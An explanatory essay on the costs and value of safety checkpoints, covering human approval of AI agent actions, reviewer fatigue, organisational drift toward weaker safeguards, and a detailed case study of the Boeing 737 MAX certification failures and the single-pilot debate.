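# Seamless AI Integration and the Safeguards That Slow It Down

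## What a checkpoint costs and when it is worth having

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands or changing files. A programmer might tell one to free up disk space on a work computer. The agent lists the folders, finds several gigabytes of old test data and prepares a command to delete it. Before the command runs, a box on the screen shows the command and two buttons, one to allow it and one to refuse it. The job waits until the programmer presses one of them, even if she is at lunch.

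A checkpoint is a point at which work or an automated action must stop until a person, a test or another system lets it continue. Checkpoints are much older than AI. Aircraft makers, reactor operators and software companies rely on them, and people in all those trades complain about them because every checkpoint adds friction, meaning time, effort and interruption for the people or systems passing through it. Friction matters more when people are in a hurry, as some are in most organisations. Safety researchers use the term "production pressure" for the pull of schedules, costs and output targets on decisions that also affect safety.

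A checkpoint produces a miss (a false negative) when it lets a dangerous action through, and a false stop (a false positive) when it blocks or delays a harmless one. A programmer who clicks "allow" on a request to delete the only copy of last year's results commits a miss. If she refuses to let worthless files be deleted, that is a false stop, and the disk stays full. When a person does the checking, misses are more likely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough scrutiny. Automation bias can affect the first request of the morning. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless, takes longer to set in.

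### Kinds of checkpoint

Some checkpoints come between a finished product and its users. In pre-release testing, a car, drug or AI model must pass set trials before it can be released. In a staged release, the developer gives the new system to a small group first and widens access only if set measures, such as the number of crashes, stay within limits. A test finds the faults its designers thought to look for. A staged release can also reveal faults that nobody imagined, though a few users have to run into them first.

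Other checkpoints happen during the work. A hold point is a step in a written procedure where work must stop until a named person signs off, such as the inspection of a weld before builders cover the pipe with concrete. A second review is less strict. A colleague who did not do the work reads it before it takes effect, as happens with code changes at many software companies. The approval prompt in the opening example resembles a second review, except that the checker is usually the person who set the task and wants it finished, and may not have opened the files.

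An interlock is a device that makes an unsafe action impossible until set conditions are met, so it doesn't rely on anyone's attention. A microwave oven, for example, will not start with its door open. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) quote a 1915 factory safety principle that if an operator's act is essential to safety, the machine's design should make it "mechanically necessary" to perform that act before going on. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a missing permission. An agent without write access to the backup drive cannot erase the backup, whatever anyone clicks.

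### The basic calculation

A checkpoint pays for itself when

p × d × L > c + f × k

The left side is the average loss prevented per action, where p is the chance that an action is harmful, d is the share of harmful actions that the checkpoint catches, and L is the loss avoided with each catch. The right side is the average cost of preventing that loss, where c is the cost of one review, including the delay, f is the rate of false stops, and k is the cost of each false stop.

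In this invented example, 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $50,000, and a review costs $0.50, which is half a minute of someone paid $60 an hour. Without a check, the expected loss is $5 per action ($50,000 ÷ 10,000), so a $0.50 review breaks even if it catches 10% of the harmful actions. If the reviewer also stops 2% of harmless actions by mistake, at $5 each, this adds about $0.10 per action, since nearly all actions are harmless. The total cost rises to $0.60, and the check has to catch 12% to break even.

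Twelve per cent is a low threshold, which even a reviewer who missed four out of five harmful actions would meet. But the threshold changes sharply with the likelihood and size of the loss. If harmful actions are ten times rarer, at 1 in 100,000, a check can save at most $0.50 an action, so even a perfect reviewer costs more than it saves at $0.60. With the original odds and a loss of $5 million, catching about one harmful action in 800 is enough. The same prompt can therefore be well worth having before a command that wipes a customer database, but not before one that renames a file.

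The numbers in the inequality are hard to estimate. A company can work out the cost of a review from timesheets, but if it has never had the accident, it must guess at both the chance and the size of a rare loss. It may also guess at the wrong loss if it counts only its own bill when the harm would fall mainly on customers or bystanders. And because the inequality uses an average loss, an organisation that a single accident could destroy has reason to want much more protection than the break-even point would justify.

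### When the reviewer tires

So far d has been a fixed number, but for a human reviewer it depends on how much they have already reviewed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes two hypothetical set-ups for the same coding agent, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. A dangerous command may get less scrutiny in the second, even though most people would call it the safer set-up. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve".

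Turan puts this into a formula for the reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews he or she can do before attention starts to fall. Up to that number, the inner maximum is zero and reliability is 1, so the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers reliability by a fixed amount, the slope, until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches all dangerous actions in the first 25 reviews, 80% at the 35th, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

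The simulation runs this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. An automated filter gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the human reviewer. If the threshold is high, some dangerous actions pass without review. Lowering it sends more of them to the reviewer, along with many harmless ones that use up the reviewer's attention. The fewest dangerous actions pass at a threshold somewhere between the extremes.

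| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, with a capacity of 25, sending every action to a human lets 57% of dangerous actions pass, compared with 42% when the filter sends only the riskier ones. The fatigue in the simulation is an assumption. Approval fatigue has been measured among programmers who use coding agents, but Turan's curve is not based on those measurements, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the curve's assumed shape. The percentages should not be generalized. Two-thirds of the 125 test actions are ones that a person ought to approve or block, which is unlike an ordinary working day, and the filter performs poorly on them. The formula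 also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs and that breaks don't restore attention. Even so, if attention falls at all steeply as the load rises, then past some point more review reduces safety.

The result also shows that the basic calculation is incomplete, because the inequality compares a checkpoint only with having none. Sending every action to this reviewer catches 43% of the dangerous ones, far above the 12% needed in the invented example, so the checkpoint is worth having by that test. But sending only 64% of actions catches 58% of the dangerous ones and takes about a third less of the reviewer's time.

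### The case for speed

Delay causes losses even when nobody is tired, because a system that would save money or lives saves neither while it waits for clearance. In another invented case, a bank has an AI system that would save it $40,000 a day, and a safety test would hold the system back for 30 days, at a cost of $1.2 million. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost $50 million, and the test would find half of such faults, it prevents an expected loss of $1.25 million, which is only $50,000 more than the delay costs. To be worth the delay, a second month of testing would have to find more than 96% of the faults that the first month missed.

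In industries with strict safety rules, government agencies commonly set an acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Özcan found this in a comparison of nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Safety engineers don't generally ask for certainty either. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a critique of accident theory from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that if operators had to resolve every uncertainty before use, most high-risk systems would have to shut down, and society would lose their benefits.

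Human review can also be the largest running cost of an AI agent. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), an advice article for business leaders, estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, make up 20 to 25%. These shares exclude the cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The article names no bank and doesn't explain the method behind the estimate, but Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, described it as a finding in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. McKinsey adds that tasks such as writing code have much higher token costs, so their split would be different.

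Even taken at face value, a high share is weak evidence of too much review. If token prices halved and the amount of review stayed the same, a 75% share would rise to about 86%. The same article gives a more useful comparison for a different job, opening an account for a new bank customer, where McKinsey would expect risk staff and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agents' runs. In its illustration, the job takes five to seven agents and two to four teams of people overseeing them, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30. If those numbers are right, the bank can pay for a lot of human checking and keep most of the saving.

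McKinsey nevertheless tells managers to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need costly human intervention. This can be sound advice when the redesign removes the cause of an exception, because that reduces both cost and risk. Merely raising the threshold for calling a human saves money without reducing the risk, but the two kinds of redesign look the same on a quarterly cost report.

### Why organisations let checkpoints weaken

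A checkpoint costs someone money every day, while the loss it guards against is rare and does not happen at all if the checkpoint works. Sociologists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about how organisations respond to that imbalance and whether good management can correct it.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems it could not. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed what became known as normal accident theory. As Dulac and colleagues describe it, the theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves little time to step in. Where both are high, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident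 no one could have foreseen, which is why Perrow called such accidents "normal". He concluded that society should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Perrow's argument counts against answering every accident with another checkpoint, because each added safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Redundant safeguards can also encourage people to take more risk.

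Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that some dangerous operations run for years with very few accidents. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They credited the low number of accidents to organisational habits: leaders who prioritised both safety and performance, a culture of reliability, constant learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy, such as people who check one another's work.

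Dulac and colleagues disagree with both positions. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the coupling or fit interlocks, and some of these changes make a system simpler. They also argue that the operations in the high-reliability studies were not tightly coupled to begin with. Air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather with little loss, because the main purpose of the exercise is to launch and land aircraft safely. Few companies are in that position, because they exist to make or sell something, and that goal competes with safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted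 down to a construction milestone for the International Space Station, while its managers kept saying that safety came first.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this competition weakens safeguards without anybody deciding that it should. It pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: the points where the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, and the work stops being safe. Managers push away from the financial boundary, and workers drift away from the workload boundary as they look for easier ways to do the job. Both movements lead toward the safety boundary, and people find out where it is by crossing it.

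Layers of protection make the drift harder to see. If somebody skips one of several safeguards, nothing happens, because the others hold. That person concludes that the step was unnecessary, and cannot know that a colleague in another department has concluded the same about a different step. The decisions that led the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise to capsize off Zeebrugge in 1987 came from people in charge of ship design, cargo, passengers, harbours and timetables. Each was saving time or money in a sensible way, and none had a view of the whole. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay under steady cost pressure, and that safety campaigns counter this only while people keep them up. He thought it more promising to make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it, and that working close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a wide margin that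 erodes unnoticed.

Workers have the most reason to bypass a checkpoint when it is slow and seldom finds anything, so an organisation that adds many checks that seem to take little effort may be weakening the ones it needs.

Rasmussen's workers depart from the written procedure, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a more troubling problem in the records of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings in the booster rockets had failed in the cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

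The presidential commission that investigated the disaster described schedule pressure, broken rules and withheld information, and Vaughan began her research expecting to write about misconduct. But in the thirteenth month, Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster*, she examined the three most controversial supposed rule violations and found that the managers had fully complied with NASA's rules. She then reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged O-rings for years. Each time engineers studied the damage and made a repair, the next shuttle also came back, and the agency came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from the standard becomes the new standard after it is repeated without disaster.

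In this account, the reviews before launch took place, the right people attended, and they followed procedure, but their idea of what should stop a launch had shifted. Punishing rule-breakers would not correct that, since nobody broke the rules, and neither would another review by the same people with the same idea. Vaughan calls the outcome "mistake, not misconduct". The overruling of engineers on the last evening seems to contradict that judgement, but Columbia Magazine notes that they lacked the data to persuade managers who had seen the shuttle return again and again. The doubters had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Production pressure can easily shift the burden of proof this way, making a checkpoint much weaker than one where the people who want to proceed must prove that it is safe.

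### Accident research and AI

Kroll and colleagues make the current case for applying this body of work to AI, arguing that AI safety does not need to be invented from scratch. In the disasters they review, people knew of the hazards beforehand and the organisation did not act on them. They see the same conditions in AI companies: incentives that reward launches and growth, safety reviewers without veto power, and a constant rush that participants describe as a race. One of their examples of rush is Chernobyl, where operators ran a planned safety test many hours late, deep into the night, because factories needed the electricity to meet end-of-quarter quotas. Their example of bad incentives is the commercial pressure at Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX.

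They argue that using a human as a backup for an automated system generally works badly, because someone who is not actively in control grows complacent and loses track of the situation. This mechanism differs from Turan's, and it suggests that reviewers can lose attention when they have too little work as well as too much.

The other point is who may stop a launch and when that is decided. Large internet companies use an error budget, which limits how long a service may be down. A service with a target of 99.9% availability may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up that allowance, the company delays new features. Engineers then do not have to argue for safety against a deadline, because their managers agreed to the rule before there was one. Leaders can usually still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review afterwards.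 An outage hurts the company itself, which gives it a reason to keep its own rule. Where safety runs against a company's interests in both the short and the long term, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

A serious objection to borrowing checklists from aviation is that much AI work lacks all the conditions that make them useful there. Engineers know how aircraft fail, the checklist covers those failures, and feedback comes quickly when a step is wrong. Developers training a new model may not know what a dangerous fault would look like, and may not find out for months whether a check did any good. Staff would then see no effect from the forms and learn to fill them in without thinking, which is a form of normalization of deviance.

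High-reliability researchers themselves supply some of the evidence for this. La Porte and Consolini, whom Dulac and colleagues quote, wrote that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and work with stable, well-understood processes. The space shuttle was never like that. At any given time it flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each permitting launch despite an unresolved potential problem. It also had about 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or remove a layer of its protection. AI development looks more like the shuttle than like air traffic control. Özcan observed a related difference in regulation. Makers of aircraft or drugs usually test for conditions set in advance, whereas AI developers watch for loosely defined conditions and may respond in loosely defined ways, under oversight that rests mostly on voluntary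 commitments.

Kroll and colleagues concede that documentation, checklists and risk exercises can turn into empty ritual, and that little research has examined whether the many standards for documenting AI systems improve safety. They see little use in a checklist if failing it has no consequences.

The objection is strong against checklists for frontier research and much weaker elsewhere. Plenty of AI use is ordinary, and any system administrator could list today the ways an agent that deletes files or sends payments can do damage. Some safeguards also work without anyone knowing how the failure will come about. Dulac and colleagues remark that nobody has to predict every cause of shipwreck to put lifeboats on a ship. A spending limit, a withheld permission or a staged release likewise caps the damage from causes nobody has thought of. These safeguards can drift as well, for example when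 somebody raises the limit for a busy week and forgets to lower it.

For checkpoints that do rely on human judgement, Pan's article in The Business Times proposes that banks should be able to explain which risk each one controls. The amount of review should depend on the money at stake, the effect on customers, the uncertainty, and whether anyone can undo the action. Pan allows that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for audit or accountability even if the reviewer hardly ever intervenes. But a reviewer who approves requests out of habit also hardly ever intervenes. An organisation can tell the two cases apart by deliberately inserting harmful requests and counting how many the reviewer stops, which measures d directly. Software operators already do something similar when they break parts of their own running systems to test the defences.

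## Boeing 737 MAX: a new aircraft meant to need no new simulator training

Boeing once measured a human safeguard in a similar way. In November 2012, one of its test pilots flew a simulator in which new flight-control software activated when it should not have. The pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft, assumes in its guidance that pilots respond to such a fault within four seconds. Boeing still relied on pilots to respond quickly enough when it built the 737 MAX, and it left the software out of their manuals. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

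The fullest account of how this happened is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff chose which documents to quote, but many are Boeing's own emails and minutes, which are easier to trust than the report's characterizations of them.

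### What similarity was worth

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with the new Airbus A320neo. Airlines already had thousands of pilots qualified on the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG). If the two aircraft handled alike, a pilot could fly both on the same day.

The FAA ranks the extra training that pilots need for a new variant from Level A, which requires only reading, up to Level E. Boeing wanted the training to go no higher than Level B, a computer course with no simulator, and to take 16 hours or less. The FAA eventually estimated that pilots could finish the approved course in about two hours.

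Avoiding simulator training saved airlines mainly time. As late as January 2020, there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one of them for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. With two pilots per four-hour session and five sessions a day, American would have needed 420 days to train them all.

Boeing backed the promise financially in a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, its first US customer for the MAX. It agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX delivered if the airline's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably for any reason. If the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse the direct training costs beyond 10 hours. Elsewhere, the House committee describes the clause as a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The two versions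 differ slightly, since pilots could in principle take a simulator course once and then fly both models. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, and the committee estimated Boeing's exposure at between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Boeing sold the aircraft on the promise that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. It made this promise to Ethiopian Airlines in March 2014, in slides with a small note that certification was pending, and to the public in a press release that July, two years before the FAA's provisional ruling.

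Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, described Level B as a "design objective" within the company. A decision that the regulator was supposed to make about the finished aircraft therefore limited what engineers could put into it. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which shows a computed speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

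### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines were larger than the NG's and in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose without any command from the pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down.

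MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the fuselage that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that angle grows too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had two sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read far too high, the software lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. A pilot could trim the nose back up, but MCAS could activate again while the false reading lasted. To stop it altogether, the crew had to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer's motor.

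In March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority over the stabilizer at low speed. The aircraft needed the change to meet the FAA's safety requirements for behaviour near a stall. Within hours Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

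Pilots were therefore the last defence against a fault in a system they had never heard of. The 2012 simulator result came from one run by one pilot, which could not show how long an average crew would take. It was a strong reason to run more tests, particularly as an airline crew would have less experience of the aircraft than a Boeing test pilot. Boeing instead copied the result into at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The result may have become less alarming as it grew familiar, which would make it a small case of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

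### How each checkpoint let it through

Boeing's own safety assessment came first. In such an assessment, engineers estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, which determines how closely others examine the system. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical because it assumed that pilots would deal with a malfunction. After the 2016 redesign, it did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures. It also left out the case in which one sensor failed and the other then gave false readings. Its engineers considered this combination extremely improbable, although they had judged that it would be "potentially catastrophic" if the pilots reacted slowly.

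The FAA's certification review depended on what Boeing disclosed. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing also argued to regulators that the system had already performed well on a military tanker, the KC-46. They add that the MAX version had key differences that nobody explained to pilots.

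In May 2015 the FAA's Seattle office for pilot training disputed Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator. It listed six new systems on the MAX that might require more training, but MCAS was not one of them. Boeing later satisfied the FAA on all six, and in August 2016 the agency provisionally approved Level B.

Much of the review took place inside Boeing. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets approved companies do certification work on its behalf, and Boeing employees called authorized representatives check designs against the FAA's rules. The FAA has a practical reason to delegate, since it cannot duplicate Boeing's expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026), from the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more.

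That expertise led some representatives to question MCAS, but not all of their concerns reached the FAA. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, a representative raised the danger of false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots discounted the concern, and the representative did not take it to the FAA. At least four representatives knew of the 10-second result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. Boeing said that no rule required it to share the documents containing the result.

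These employees worked for Boeing, whose schedule they could delay. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, 39% of those who answered perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not ask about MCAS, so it cannot explain why any particular employee stayed silent. But a checkpoint is weak if nothing has to stop when a reviewer raises a doubt, however well the reviewers understand the design.

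Pilot training was the remaining safeguard, and Forkner worked hard to keep the required level low. When some foreign airlines asked in 2017 about simulator sessions for their NG pilots, he opposed the idea and talked at least one of them out of it. That December he wrote to a colleague that his efforts saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

More simulator hours alone might not have been enough. A course on the six systems that worried the Seattle office would not have prepared pilots for MCAS unless the instructor had known to simulate its failure. The silence about MCAS therefore probably did more harm than the lack of simulator training.

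Boeing also meant pilots to see an alert on the cockpit display when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software had tied the alert to an optional indicator, so it did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft. Boeing noticed the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines that it never sent. Neither Boeing nor the FAA regarded the alert as critical to safety, but Indonesian investigators later concluded that its absence denied the Lion Air crew valid information about what was going wrong.

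### The crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the flight to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. Airliners carry a second pilot partly to catch the first one's mistakes, but on this flight a third pilot, riding in the spare seat, had to recognise the problem and tell the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not record that the crew had cut the power.

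The next crew took off from Jakarta the following morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A rescue diver died during the search.

In the following days, Boeing and the FAA each issued advice to MAX pilots without naming MCAS. The FAA had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people.

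Despite that estimate, the FAA let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. As with Challenger, those who wanted to halt flights had to prove the danger. Boeing meanwhile proposed Level A training for MCAS, which meant some reading. On 1 March 2019 the FAA warned that this might not be enough.

Nine days later Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false reading from one sensor had triggered MCAS four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

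The US grounding lasted 20 months. When it ended in November 2020, airlines had 387 of the aircraft and Boeing had built about 450 more that it could not deliver, according to Fortune (2020). *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. Even the full penalty owed to Southwest would have been small by comparison. Boeing's losses do not include the greatest harm, which was to the passengers, the crews and their families.

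### Engineering error or commercial pressure?

These events can be explained with little reference to commercial pressure. New engines caused a handling problem, engineers solved it with software, they strengthened the software to meet a stall requirement, and nobody redid the failure analysis. Teal told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. Both he and Leverkuhn said they were largely unaware of the Southwest contract. The House committee itself attributes the lack of redundancy in MCAS to faulty assumptions, and cites cost more directly for other omissions, such as the synthetic airspeed indicator.

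The two executives also denied that the training goal was about money. Leverkuhn said a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit should not have to keep remembering which aircraft it is. This is a reasonable argument for making the two aircraft behave alike, but not for hiding the software that makes them alike, since pilots most need to know about it when it fails and the aircraft behave differently.

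Both accidents involved the same design, though some of its defenders blamed the airlines. Poor maintenance did contribute to the Lion Air crash, and the previous crew's incomplete log entry left the next crew without a useful clue. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical trouble before its last flight, and the Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s. Under FAA guidance, manufacturers should consider whether a crew can handle a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength".

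The engineering error best explains why the aircraft dived, but commercial pressure is a more convincing explanation for why the error survived from 2012 to 2018, because treating MCAS as new or dangerous would have put Level B at risk. That connection is explicit in the June 2013 minutes. The Southwest contract could affect engineers who did not know about it, because the training goal had already reached the design team as a requirement. The evidence that commercial pressure also explains the single sensor and the failure analysis that nobody repeated is weaker, and haste and ordinary oversight are both plausible causes.

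Following the rules more strictly would not have fully solved the problem, either. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were at fault.

### The repairs

Before US airlines could fly the MAX again, the FAA required new flight-control software that compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabilizer farther than pilots can counteract with the control column. These limits are close to interlocks and add almost no friction to a flight. The FAA also required a working disagreement alert.

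Simulator training returned as well. Boeing had reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended it for all MAX pilots, and the FAA undertook to approve each US airline's training programme. The training delayed Southwest's first MAX flights by months, Fortune reported, because the airline planned to put all its pilots through the new course first. The software already guards against the known fault, so the training justifies this delay mainly by preparing pilots for failures that the software does not prevent.

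In December 2020 Congress changed the certification process with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates findings on critical design features. A company supervisor who interferes with those employees' work can face a civil penalty.

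The law also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The FAA had earlier excused the MAX from having one, partly because of the expense. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for the two MAX variants still awaiting approval and required additional safety features in return.

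### Oversight of Boeing up to 2026

The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. Every new aircraft needs this certificate, the last step of production, to confirm that it is safe to operate. FAA inspectors began issuing the MAX certificates in November 2019, and when the grounding ended the FAA promised to review each new aircraft in person. In 2022 it also took over issuing certificates for another Boeing model, the 787, because of production defects.

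This addressed a different weakness from the one MCAS exposed, because an inspector who checks a finished aircraft against its approved design will pass it even if the design is wrong. Boeing's representatives continued to do other certification work throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's authorization for three years.

A production failure followed in January 2024, when a door-sized panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA capped MAX production and later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported. The accident also ended an attempt FAA officials had begun in August 2023 to give certificate authority back to Boeing. According to View from the Wing, the US transportation department's inspector general found that the attempt was not based on objective criteria, that problems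 found in 737 inspections were increasing, and that the case for the 787 relied on just three inspections.

The next attempt to return certification authority to Boeing was based on better evidence. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the two sets of inspections produced "comparable production quality findings", according to the FAA (2026), and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority for all new aircraft of both types. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described the certification work as crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production and improve its finances.

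Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two groups of inspectors. But without planted defects, similar findings could also mean that both groups miss the same defects. Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing them. The FAA says that it will continue its own audits and inspections, and that its staff can now spend more time on problems earlier in production.

Boeing still faces production pressure. It raised output from 42 to 47 aircraft a month after a review with the FAA, according to CAPA's *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate*. In October 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that production at that rate was taking longer than expected to stabilise. According to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026), Boeing will miss its target of delivering 500 of its 737s for the year and now plans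 to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027.

The higher rate depends on a new assembly line, the North Line. In late November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the line had passed one regulatory step. Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line.

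## Flying with one pilot: a cost saving that had to prove itself safe

After the first 737 MAX crash, people who wanted to ground the aircraft had to prove that it was dangerous. In Europe, by contrast, aircraft makers that wanted airliners to fly with one pilot at the controls had to show that this would be as safe as flying with two. In June 2025, researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that nobody could yet show this.

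### Who wanted fewer pilots

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit held a pilot, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Now it holds two pilots, and *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a single pilot as the "logical next step". But EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

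Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether one pilot could be enough, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to bring smaller crews to long-haul flights by 2025. Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt the idea.

The proposal had two stages. In the first, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly while the other slept. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting, and eMCO would let two pilots cover some of those flights. The second stage, single-pilot operations, would have only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

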